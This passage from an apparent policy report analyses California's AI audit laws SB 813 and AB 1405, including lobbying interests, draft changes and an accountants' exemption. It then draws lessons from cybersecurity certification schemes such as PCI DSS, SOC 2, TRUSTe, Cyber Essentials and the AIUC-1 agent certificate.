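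The two laws govern who may sell certain audits and who may call itself an IVO, but neither requires an AI company to buy an audit. The argument was therefore about the terms of a market that later laws may create. California's legislature had been reluctant to create that market directly, and dropped audit requirements from SB 53, on frontier models, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, before passing both in 2025.

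### Who took a position

Before a California committee hears a bill, its staff write an analysis that ends with a list of organizations for and against it. Agencies that make rules publish comment letters, which are often more useful because they contain the exact wording a group wants. Lobbying registers help identify groups that stay off these lists. California requires organizations that employ lobbyists to report every quarter how much they spent and which bills they tried to influence. The federal government and the EU also keep registers. An entry shows that a firm cared about a bill, but seldom shows which clause it cared about or which side it took.

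All these records have gaps. A company can let its trade association speak for it, and nobody has to record an informal conversation. The people who compile a record may also have a stake in the bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, chaired the committee whose staff first analyzed it. Their analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), said the bill would "help promote this burgeoning industry" of AI auditing. Three advocacy groups and no vendors supported the bill at that stage, so some legislators wanted the industry to grow before any seller had publicly asked them for help.

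In the California legislature, a bill's sponsor is the outside organization that proposes it and campaigns for it, while its author is the legislator who carries it. A nonprofit called Fathom sponsored SB 813, so it is clear who asked for that bill. AB 1405 had no outside sponsor.

### What the supporters sell

Fathom's *Open Letter* states that philanthropists fund the organization and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier AI labs. This answers the suspicion that developers were paying for a friendly private regulator, but not the suspicion that Fathom wanted a role for itself under its own bill.

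The 2025 version had the attorney general designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Fathom, which hoped to become one, told legislative staff that probably only a handful of organizations, itself included, had the necessary expertise, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill doubted that anyone else in the country could qualify. The bill also required the attorney general to designate at least one certifier, which the groups read as applying even if no applicant was good enough.

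A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it can still gain fees, staff and influence from a role that the law creates. Fathom may well have believed that it was the best candidate and that the public needed the work done. Legislators still had to judge the design without relying on that belief. Requiring a post to be filled when the sponsor expects few competitors for it is poor design, whoever the sponsor is.

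In April 2025, SB 813's only supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. By July 2026 the list had grown to ten organizations and four academics, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Eticas, which audits algorithms, had the clearest commercial interest. Most of the others were advocacy groups, such as Oakland Privacy, Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The list also included the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, and Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder. Funders may have given money to an organization that would do the audits, or own part of one, which is worth checking. Another supporter was Meridian Governance Inc. An aide would need to look up whether it sells audits, software or advice before counting it as a vendor or an advocate.

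OpenAI, which would buy audits rather than sell them, also supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). At the same time, it was urging Congress to adopt national requirements.

The bill's listed supporters include both of Yandle's types, "bootleggers" who would profit from it and "Baptists" who back it on moral grounds, but the Baptists greatly outnumber the bootleggers. If audit firms did drive the bill, they did so without registering their support.

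### SB 813, draft by draft

Legislative websites usually let readers compare two versions of a bill with the changes marked. The official summary at the top of the bill, which California calls the digest, is a quick way to find the big changes. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the digests of successive versions. Finding small changes requires reading the clauses.

| Version | Who would approve assessors | What an audited developer would get in court |
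|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Near-total immunity for injury and property damage |
| Amendments agreed for the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general, with rules on conflicts of interest | A presumption that the developer took due care |
| June 2026 | State agency, using criteria from a new seven-member commission | No special protection |
| Amendments proposed in July 2026 | The same, with a changed commission | A court could consider the audit but need not accept it |
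| Digest of the enacted law | Government Operations Agency | No protection mentioned |

Under the March 2025 version, a defendant could defeat a lawsuit by showing that a certifier had approved the AI system at the time of the injury, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. The protection covered businesses that used the system as well as its developer. Senate Judiciary Committee staff gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and sends its cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

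Developers and their customers would have escaped the ordinary duty to take care. Certifiers would have gained customers, and anyone injured later would have lost most of their right to sue. The staff also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless an injured person's evidence showed otherwise. The presumption protected only developers, and it made a certificate much less valuable than it would have been with immunity.

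A later rewrite removed the presumption and assigned standard-setting to a commission. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presented the standards as voluntary and the two bills as a pair, one for the standards and the other for the auditors. Fathom remained as sponsor even though the bill no longer contained the feature most likely to bring certifiers paying clients. This counts somewhat against the view that Fathom mainly wanted income, although a group may accept a smaller gain when it can't get the larger one.

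The July 2026 amendments changed who would fill one of the commission's seven seats. The June draft gave the seat to the president of the California Board of Accountancy, the state body that licenses and disciplines accountants, or to a person the president chose. The amendments gave it to a licensed accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession" and has experience providing assurance for AI and other technology. This moved the seat from a regulator of accountants to a representative of people who sell audits. Neither version reserved a seat for specialist AI auditors or nonprofit evaluators.

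Other amendments made that day also suited accountants. The commission would have had to consider standards from accountancy bodies and, where practicable, align its own standards with existing professional ones. It could have accepted reports that companies had already bought to meet similar requirements. The draft had defined the minimum standard by whether a system met legal requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability and security. The new definition referred to "operational effectiveness" and to the design and implementation of internal controls, which accountants have long examined.

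Most of this has a decent public justification. A commission that writes audit standards needs someone who has done audits, and a company should not pay twice for the same check. The new definition is harder to defend because it moves part of the minimum standard from what a system does to how a company manages it.

Committee staff attributed one of the July changes, which let the legislature appoint some of the commissioners, to a request from Encode, an advocacy organization. They attributed the others, including the accountant's seat, only to "stakeholder feedback". An aide who reads that phrase should call the author's office and ask which stakeholders.

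The final version dropped the commission, so whoever wanted the seat lost it. According to the digest, the commission's work on IVOs goes to the Government Operations Agency, which has until January 1, 2028 to act. The agency must convene working groups of interested parties and report their findings to the legislature. Accountants, specialist auditors and developers can all seek influence in these groups, and the membership lists will be worth reading for the same reason as the lists of supporters.

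Some changes look important but only tidy the wording. One late draft replaced a "registered" IVO with a "designated" one. This only made the wording consistent, because the same digest already defined IVOs as organizations designated by the agency. Without that definition, the edit could have been a way to shut out newcomers, since registration is normally open to anyone who meets the conditions, while designation lets the state choose.

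### AB 1405, draft by draft

AB 1405's details changed more than its purpose. The table compares the version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) with the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| Subject | July 2025 | Enacted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the client | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only while the person is working on the audit |
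| Auditing a recent employer | Banned if the client had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | Banned for a person whose job there, in the previous 12 months, involved material responsibility for the matter under audit |
| Audits covered | Audits by an independent auditor that a state statute requires | Audits of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law |
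| Registration | Required from 2027 before conducting a covered audit | Required from 2029 to offer, sell or conduct one |
| Licensed accountants | Same rules as other auditors | Partly exempt |

The first change is the clearest loosening. The 2025 text made auditors wait a year before taking a job with a client, while the enacted law lets them start as soon as they finish the report. The law does forbid seeking or negotiating a job during the audit, which the older text did not, but an unwritten understanding that a lenient auditor will be hired later will be hard to prove. Audit firms and their clients both gain from the change. There is also a legitimate argument for it, because people who can audit AI are scarce and some might refuse the work if they had to wait a year to join a client.

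The second change is more mixed. Under the older wording, an "auditor" could be a whole firm, and someone might have argued that a client "employed" the firm by hiring it for last year's audit, which would have barred any firm from auditing the same client two years in a row. The new wording removes that doubt by applying to individuals. But it also lets somebody who left a client's marketing department last month audit that client's AI.

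Other parts of the enacted law are stricter than the 2025 version. Auditors may not assess a system or process that they materially helped to design or operate for the client, which seriously limits firms that sell both consulting and audits. Each report must describe what the auditor did not examine and any important gaps in the auditor's access. But the enacted law omits two rules from the 2025 version, which prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report and restricted what they could disclose about clients. General laws against fraud still apply, and clients can demand confidentiality by contract.

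The ban on unregistered auditors sets a low barrier, though it resembles the control over entry that Stigler expected every industry to seek. An applicant gives contact details, lists the relevant laws and any accreditations, describes its services in up to 500 words and supplies its operating procedure. The state may not charge more than the registry reasonably costs to run, and the law requires no exam and does not limit the number of auditors. A competent newcomer could probably register within weeks. But the agency may adopt further professional standards, which could raise the barrier with much less public attention than a bill attracts.

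### What the accountants got

The exemption covers people and firms with a California accountancy license or permit. The law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards, including the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They must still cover the legally required subjects in their reports, register, keep records for ten years and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. If an accountant breaks the law, the agency refers the case to the accountancy board for investigation, but it can remove other auditors from the registry on its own.

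Accountants can fairly answer that they already have a regulator and an ethics code that covers independence, and that a second set of rules would add cost without much protection. That is a better reason to exempt them from duplicate rules than from new ones. The list of duties that accountants are "deemed to satisfy" includes the agency's power to add professional standards. On a plain reading, if the agency later adopts a stricter conflict-of-interest rule for AI auditors, it will bind a specialist firm but not an accounting firm that follows the AICPA's code.

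A rough calculation shows how this advantage could grow. Suppose a future law makes 400 companies buy a $50,000 audit each year, and accounting firms do half of them. If the exemption saves $2,000 of work per audit, it is worth $400,000 a year to those firms and gives each a cost advantage of 4% of the fee. If the agency then adopts a stricter standard that costs other auditors another $10,000 per audit, the advantage rises to $12,000, or 24% of the fee, and the standard unintentionally pushes clients towards accounting firms. The exemption is worth little without mandated audits, so an aide should look at it again whenever a bill proposes a new audit requirement.

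### Who asked for the exemption

The available records do not show who asked for the exemption, but they do show roughly when it appeared. The Senate Appropriations Committee shelved AB 1405 in August 2025 and still held it on July 1, 2026. The exemption came after that, in the same amendment that rewrote the whole bill and moved the start date to 2029. It is easy to lose track of a single request in such a rewrite, because nearly every line changes at once.

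The California Society of CPAs (CalCPA), which has nearly 40,000 members, had an obvious motive. *California Counts on California CPAs*, its 2026 packet for legislators, urges them to build AI assurance on the accountants' existing framework and warns against relying on providers "without comparable independence, professional standards, or regulatory oversight". The packet does not mention AB 1405 or request an exemption. CalCPA has won this kind of change before. An earlier bill, AB 2415, would have required some people who deal with property tax assessors to register with the state. CalCPA obtained amendments that excluded accountants' routine work and then dropped its opposition, but the governor vetoed the bill.

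The accountancy board is another possible source of the exemption. Its legislative committee discussed both AI bills and raised concerns about the oversight of AI auditors who aren't accountants, according to Starbridge's meeting summary, *California Board of Accountancy Legislative Committee Legislative Committee Meeting*. Business groups are a third possible source. In their letter against the 2025 version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations wanted auditors to be "standards-bound professionals" with certified credentials and legal accountability. Licensed accountants fit that description better than anyone else in the market. Or the legislators' staff may have thought of the exemption themselves, to avoid regulating one profession twice.

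CalCPA is the obvious candidate to have requested the exemption, but its motive and past practice do not show that it did. The next places to look are the committee analyses from August 2026, the lobbying reports that CalCPA and the large accounting firms filed for that summer, and the letters in the authors' files. Until somebody finds a document showing the request, a journalist can fairly write that the exemption benefits accountants and that accountants had lobbied for AI rules built on their framework, but not that they obtained the exemption.

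### What the opponents wanted

Opponents have interests too, and an aide should check them the same way. Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members earn fees from lawsuits, opposed the 2025 immunity. It pointed out that a developer could already tell a court that it had followed a certifier's standards, and that the court could reject this defense if the standards were poor. The group was plainly self-interested, but it was right. The immunity would only have added protection for developers in cases where a court would have found them careless.

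Two of the three advocacy groups that opposed SB 813 in 2025, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and TechEquity, supported AB 1405 that year. They wanted auditors but did not want certificates to block lawsuits. By July 2026, the liability protection had been removed from SB 813, and none of the consumer and advocacy groups that opposed the bill in 2025 was listed as a registered opponent. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce, which represent companies that would have to pay for audits, were still opposed.

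TechNet and the Chamber changed their arguments as the drafts changed. In 2025 TechNet wanted California to use established standards bodies and complained that the certifiers would exclude industry. In 2026 it warned of a patchwork of state rules, because Ohio and Connecticut were considering similar schemes with different definitions of good practice. The Chamber argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public notice and comment. The question was sound, because a "voluntary" standard can become compulsory in practice once courts or other laws refer to it.

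The Business Software Alliance told legislators that AI auditing lacked settled standards, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources. This was accurate, but the alliance used it to oppose AB 1405, a bill that set rules for auditors' conduct. If the profession could not mature without rules, legislators who waited for it to mature before regulating it would wait indefinitely. The alliance also made a stronger argument, that a single state should not write the rules alone.

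The commission that the Chamber had criticized was dropped, but the business groups failed to stop either law. Fathom got a law that provides for IVOs, but the advocacy groups got rid of the legal shield that Fathom had first proposed. Auditors under AB 1405 got a looser rule on changing jobs. No group got everything it wanted, as Peltzman's model would lead us to expect.

### Two audit firms ask for rules on auditors

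In November 2026, executives at two firms that sell assurance published articles responding to the White House accord and asking for rules on assessors. When vendors write in public under their own names, the reader already knows who asked, but still has to separate the merit of each request from the author's interest in it.

Desai of Schellman objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In the article, Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods, and outside review of assessors' work. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow assessment of them and then issues a favorable report.

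Most of these requests can be justified regardless of Schellman's interests. California's legislature also banned auditors from assessing their own work and required them to state the limits of each audit. Disclosing conflicts would burden Schellman as much as its rivals. But an established firm that already holds accreditation would meet minimum qualifications at little extra cost, while a new firm might need a year to meet them. Desai's article recommends accreditation "where appropriate" rather than a closed list, and says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically fit to assess every part of an AI system. It also warns against making assurance too expensive for small developers.

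The article is closer to marketing where it praises a new offering from the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination, which Schellman sells, with a certificate for AI agents and new technical tests every quarter. Quarterly testing may be sensible for systems that change quickly, but it also means four sales a year, so a legislator should want evidence that it finds problems an annual test would miss.

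The other article, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), is by Patrick Sullivan, vice president of strategy and innovation at A-LIGN, a competitor of Schellman's. The title discloses his position, and the summary openly argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Careful vendors and the public do share an interest in a credible market.

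How much A-LIGN would gain depends on what "credible" means in a rule. A-LIGN says in *AI Governance* that it has issued a quarter of the world's certificates under ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI. Sullivan is also a member of an ISO committee, according to Z/Yen's *Patrick Sullivan On The Certifier's View Of AI Standards And Regulation*. Standards bodies need people who know the work, and those people usually sell it. If a rule required assessors to prove their competence in any of several ways, A-LIGN would gain some protection from cheap rivals. If it accepted only firms that issue ISO 42001 certificates, A-LIGN would gain far more, and companies that test what models can do would be shut out. It can help to ask whether the firm would still want the same rule if a competitor held the credential.

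### Two campaigns in Europe

Testing companies made a larger and more open request during the debate on the EU's AI Act. In 2021, the European Commission proposed letting the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or lending, assess their own compliance. TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV inspection companies, wanted compulsory outside assessment for high-risk systems generally. TIC Council, the international association of testing, inspection and certification companies, also pressed for a larger role for outside assessors. Members of both associations would have done the assessments, so their commercial gain was obvious.

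The testing associations replied that a company should not be the only judge of a system that could injure people or violate their rights, and that their members had long done this work for machinery and medical devices. Lawmakers mostly turned them down, even though the industry had offices in Brussels and a century of practice. The Act kept self-assessment for most stand-alone high-risk systems, partly because existing certifiers knew product safety better than the risks of this kind of AI. It requires outside assessment for products that already needed it and for some biometric systems. The Commission can extend that requirement to more systems without a new Act, which gives the testing companies a reason to keep lobbying.

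Thorn's case is closer to Fathom's. Thorn is an American nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse. It also makes and sells Safer, software that online services use to detect images of abuse. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging and hosting services to scan for such material, and Thorn lobbied for the proposal. Journalists and privacy campaigners objected that a charity was promoting a law that could bring its own product new customers.

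Thorn answered that it is a nonprofit, that it built the software because services lacked good tools for finding abuse, and that the income supports its mission. This defense has some merit, since the proposal did not require anyone to buy from Thorn and provided for a new EU center that would offer detection tools to services, free where relevant. But a nonprofit can have sincere reasons for wanting its product to spread and still be a poor judge of the product's errors, or of what scanning does to private messages.

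Thorn had not won compulsory scanning by the end of 2025. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to limit scanning orders to suspects and to exclude encrypted messages, and in November 2025 the member governments agreed on a position without compulsory orders. Both positions allowed voluntary scanning, so Thorn could still find customers in Europe, though no law would require them to buy its product. Thorn is a charity, so an aide who searched the lobbying records only for companies would have missed it. It is therefore worth checking what every supporter sells, including charities.

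## How to check that the required test measures the danger: lessons from cybersecurity compliance

Even a mandate written in good faith can require the wrong test. The way to check is to see whether companies that pass later suffer or cause less harm than companies that fail or never take the test. Cybersecurity has more evidence on this than AI does, because companies have bought security certificates for over 20 years while attackers kept trying to break into the certified systems.

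A hospital choosing a software supplier can use a certificate as long as certified suppliers are safer, whatever the reason. A legislator who wants to require certification needs the certification itself to make suppliers safer. If certified suppliers are safer only because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates, the hospital should still look for one, but forcing careless companies to get certified may achieve nothing.

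### Documents, controls and attacks

Lawmakers who want to stop thieves from stealing patient records could require one of three tests. An assessor could confirm that each hospital has a written policy for closing the accounts of staff who leave. The assessor could instead take a sample of staff who left last year and check whether the hospital closed their accounts on time. Or testers could try to break in. Lawmakers have the same choice for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending email or paying bills.

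| What the assessor checks | Hospital records | AI agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents exist | The hospital has a policy on old accounts | The company has a list of permitted actions | Nobody follows the document |
| Controls operate | Staff closed every sampled account on time | A person approved every sampled payment | The control doesn't stop the attack |
| The system resists failure | Testers could not reach the records | Testers could not trick the agent into sending a private file | Real attackers try something else |

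Documents cost the least to check, which makes them attractive to a small agency. They have some use, since an assessor can't judge whether staff followed an unwritten policy, but a company can copy a policy in an afternoon. Attack tests measure the danger most directly. However, they depend on one team's skill over a few weeks, while a sample of controls can cover a whole year, so a good standard usually needs both attack tests and samples. A legislative aide can roughly judge a standard by counting how many of its requirements a company could meet just by writing documents.

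### Who decides what a certificate covers

The table compares three widely used schemes. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard, SOC 2 is an examination of service companies by accountants, and CMMC is the US Defense Department's program for contractors.

| | PCI DSS | SOC 2 | CMMC, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | A council founded by the card networks | The AICPA | NIST, a US government standards agency |
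| Who sets the scope | The merchant, and the assessor confirms it | The company's management | The contractor, under the department's rules |
| Who assesses | An approved assessor for the largest merchants, while most small ones assess themselves | A licensed accounting firm | An authorized assessor, or the contractor itself for some contracts |
| What the customer sees | The merchant's bank gets a statement of compliance, and shoppers get nothing | A detailed report, usually under a confidentiality agreement | The department sees the result in its own database |

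Card networks published PCI DSS in 2004 and enforce it through contracts with banks and merchants. The standard covers the systems that handle card data and any others that could affect their security. A merchant can shrink the scope by isolating its payment systems from the rest of its network. This is good security practice, but it leaves much of the company unexamined, and if the isolation is flawed, the assessment can miss systems that put card data at risk.

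A SOC 2 report must cover security, and the company buying it can add other categories, such as privacy or availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. KPMG's guide *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) tells customers to study a report's scope, the rigor of its tests and its findings, but many don't. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing departments that demand the report, receive it and move on.

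The AICPA is revising SOC 2 and is accepting comments on its draft criteria until January 15, 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). It has also proposed changes to how companies describe the systems under examination (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). Only licensed accountants may perform the examination, so the sellers' professional body decides what the product contains. Public consultation is a safeguard, but a law that required "a SOC 2 report" would let the AICPA change the legal duty later without a legislative vote. Nevada law already does something similar with payment cards by requiring merchants to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, whatever the council puts in it. A legislature can avoid this by naming a dated version and having a public agency approve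 each update.

CMMC is the most demanding of the three. At Level 2, a contractor must meet 110 requirements for protecting sensitive government information, and assessors examine records, interview staff and test systems. A contractor that scores at least 80% can receive a conditional pass if it has met the most important requirements, and then has 180 days to fix the rest. The Defense Department created the program after years of letting contractors assess their own compliance. Its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently applying the required protections.

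In its rule, the department estimated that a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor would cost a small company nearly $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. The estimate excludes the cost of the security measures themselves, which earlier rules already required. For a small firm with $1 million a year in defense sales, the certificate costs about 3.5% of those sales each year. For a firm with $500 million a year, it costs less than 0.01%. The program could therefore help large contractors in the way Salop and Scheffman describe.

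CMMC is worth the money only if it prevents enough thefts. If a theft would do $2 million of damage, a certificate costing $35,000 a year must cut the yearly chance of a theft by 1.75 percentage points to break even. The theft of a weapon design could cost far more, in which case a much smaller reduction would be enough. CMMC requirements began appearing in contracts only in November 2025, so it is too early to know how much they reduce the chance of theft.

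### A certified company is breached

In late 2013 attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million people. They got into the network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, reached the payment systems and installed software that copied card data from the cash registers. Target's security tools raised alarms, but staff did not act on them in time. Target's chief executive said the company had been certified as meeting PCI DSS that September, about two months before the theft began.

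People disagreed about what the certificate had meant. Card industry representatives have long maintained that no breached company was fully compliant when it was breached. On this view, Target had either let its controls lapse after September or never met the standard. Two banks sued Target and Trustwave, a security company they accused of missing the weaknesses. Trustwave denied that it had monitored Target's network or taken over its security. The banks soon withdrew the suit, so no court decided what an assessor should have found.

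The industry treats every breach as proof that the company was out of compliance, so no breach can count as evidence against the standard. This also means that a certificate issued in September doesn't help predict what will happen in November. Customers can't choose a company based on its compliance if only an investigation after a breach can confirm it.

One breach doesn't show that the standard is useless either. Verizon, which investigates many card thefts, reported in 2015 that in ten years it had not found a company that was fully compliant when it was breached. It also reported that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant within a year of passing their assessment. If compliance made no difference, some of the breached companies should still have been compliant, so finding none is evidence in the standard's favor. But nearly every large network has some failing, and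 an investigator who knows that thieves got in will look harder for it than an assessor did beforehand.

An AI law can reduce this kind of dispute by requiring assessors to list in each report the systems, versions and connections they examined, and to keep the evidence. After a serious incident, a regulator could then establish whether the cause was outside the scope, arose after the assessment, or was present in what the assessor examined. The standard needs changing if the cause was outside the scope, but the assessor may be at fault if they missed a cause within it.

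### SOC 2 reports on an assembly line

The parties to the Target dispute assumed that somebody had done an assessment. In early 2026, however, anonymous former customers accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of faking much of it. DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that the company gave customers invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and wrote conclusions that audit firms then signed. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the accusers used a leaked internal spreadsheet and found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve disputes the accusations and, according to Inc., attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

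The figure of 493 is weaker evidence than it looks, because honest SOC 2 reports also share a lot of standard wording. Identical test results at unrelated companies, or auditor conclusions written before the auditor saw any evidence, would be much more damaging. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote conclusions for auditors, an accusation that deserves more attention than the matching paragraphs.

A customer who reads a single report has little chance of noticing that it was mass-produced, because it can look normal by itself. Someone with hundreds of reports could notice in an afternoon. A regulator that collects every AI audit report in one place could compare them automatically, at very little cost, and question any assessor whose findings barely vary from client to client. Customers also have reason to want this, because IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*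 (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be legally liable.

Some accountants had already warned of a more ordinary version of the problem. They said promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the quality and objectivity of SOC work (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026). Automation can legitimately save time, for instance by collecting system logs. But when the software company prepares the evidence, recommends the auditor and promises a delivery date, the auditor has little room to find problems.

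### When certified websites were worse

The clearest test of whether a certificate predicts good behavior comes from privacy seals, the small badges that websites displayed in the 2000s. TRUSTe sold the best-known one, which appeared on sites such as eBay and Microsoft. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared its membership list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor typed a new email address into each site's forms and counted the messages that came back. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. (Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and disclosed this.)

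| Group of popular websites | Sites | Share rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out when a seal should reassure a consumer. It should do so only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. By Edelman's count, 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed consumer should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

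Owners of complicated sites might be more likely to want seals, and their sites might have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman therefore compared only sites with downloads or email forms, and the TRUSTe sites still did worse. They also did worse after adjustments for popularity and type of site.

TRUSTe's criteria help explain the result. They dealt mainly with privacy policies and did not restrict spyware or the amount of email a site sent, so a site could annoy or harm its visitors without breaking the rules. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants reported about themselves, and according to one source that Edelman cites, it revoked only two seals in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 led TRUSTe to require a change from a member. The Federal Trade Commission, which had endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to regulation, later charged TRUSTe with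 skipping more than 1,000 annual rechecks. TRUSTe settled the case in 2014.

In its reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. TRUSTe's claims and Edelman's findings could both be true if sites with bad practices were the most eager to buy a seal, improved a little during certification, and were still worse than average. Edelman's comparison shows what kind of sites had the seal but doesn't measure how certification changed them.

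A mandate changes this selection problem because when every company must be certified, bad companies no longer stand out by seeking certificates. But if every company also passes, then P(S | T) and P(S | not T) are both 1, and customers learn nothing from the certificate. A compulsory certificate needs either a real chance of failure or a report detailed enough to distinguish between companies. Otherwise, its only value comes from the repairs companies make to pass.

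### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, a British government certification scheme launched in 2014, appears to be a success. The government says that organizations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The scheme covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts, and defenses against malicious software. For the basic certificate, a certification body reviews the company's answers to a questionnaire. For the "Plus" version, an assessor also tests the company's systems.

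The selection problem here is the reverse of TRUSTe's, because careful companies may be more likely to apply. Suppose that each year 1% of careful companies and 10% of careless companies make a claim, and that a certificate has no effect on either. If 90% of certified companies are careful, their claim rate is 1.9%. If only 30% of uncertified companies are careful, their rate is 7.3%. Certified companies then make 74% fewer claims, even though the certificate prevented none.

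Other evidence suggests that the scheme does more than attract careful companies. Researchers at Lancaster University studied 200 known software weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. They concluded that the five protections would stop or limit nearly all of these attacks on small businesses. This supports the choice of protections, though it assumes that companies put them in place.

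St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the advice firms in its network to get the Plus certificate and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. All the firms had to take part, so the fall can't be the result of more careful firms choosing to get certified, but other security improvements made at the same time could explain some of it. An insurer could largely settle whether the certificate reduces incidents by offering it free to a randomly chosen half of its customers and comparing the two halves' claims. Governments could ask for such a trial before making a certificate compulsory, while there are still uncertified companies to compare.

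### A certificate for AI agents

In October 2026, the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) introduced the joint product that Desai praised. It pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

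AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and safety. It covers dangers such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. A SOC 2 examination might establish that a company reviews its agent's permissions every month, while AIUC's testers try to make the agent misuse them. Together, they check whether controls operate and whether the system resists attack. ISO 42001 certification does not require this kind of attack testing.

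Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes weaknesses familiar from PCI DSS and SOC 2. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company selling the agent decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data to include. Some of the safety and society controls can be met with documents alone. The seller also chooses its auditor, and the effects of this depend heavily on who pays. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. AIUC's founders answer that lenient certification would lose them money on insurance claims, but that holds only if AIUC keeps a good part of the risk and the policies cover the harm in question. A policy that pays the seller for lost business gives AIUC little reason to worry about harm to third parties.

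The accounting firm KPMG has a certificate that covers only one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews KPMG staff by voice and collects their expertise for use in client work. CFO Dive quotes KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli as saying that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk. That description is careful, but a client who hears that "KPMG's AI is certified" could easily assume more. Desai's firm, Schellman, was the first auditor that AIUC accredited, but Desai is right to warn that customers may mistake limited findings for a broad endorsement.

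The joint product is too new to have a track record. AIUC will eventually hold some of the best evidence on it, because an insurer knows both how agents scored and which ones caused losses. If a law ever gives this certificate an official role, that law should require AIUC to publish loss rates by test score. If high scorers cause as many losses as agents that barely pass, the test is measuring the wrong thing.

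### What a passing score can hide

Even a test of the right ability can mislead if the mandate doesn't specify how to count successes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and on a measure of whether a model was right consistently, across variants and repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8%. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%.

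Any of these numbers could truthfully appear on a certificate. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had gotten it wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86% doesn't mean that models fail at 14% of easy tasks in general. The questions were also unrelated to dangerous behavior. For certification, the relevant finding is how much the score moved when only the counting rule changed.

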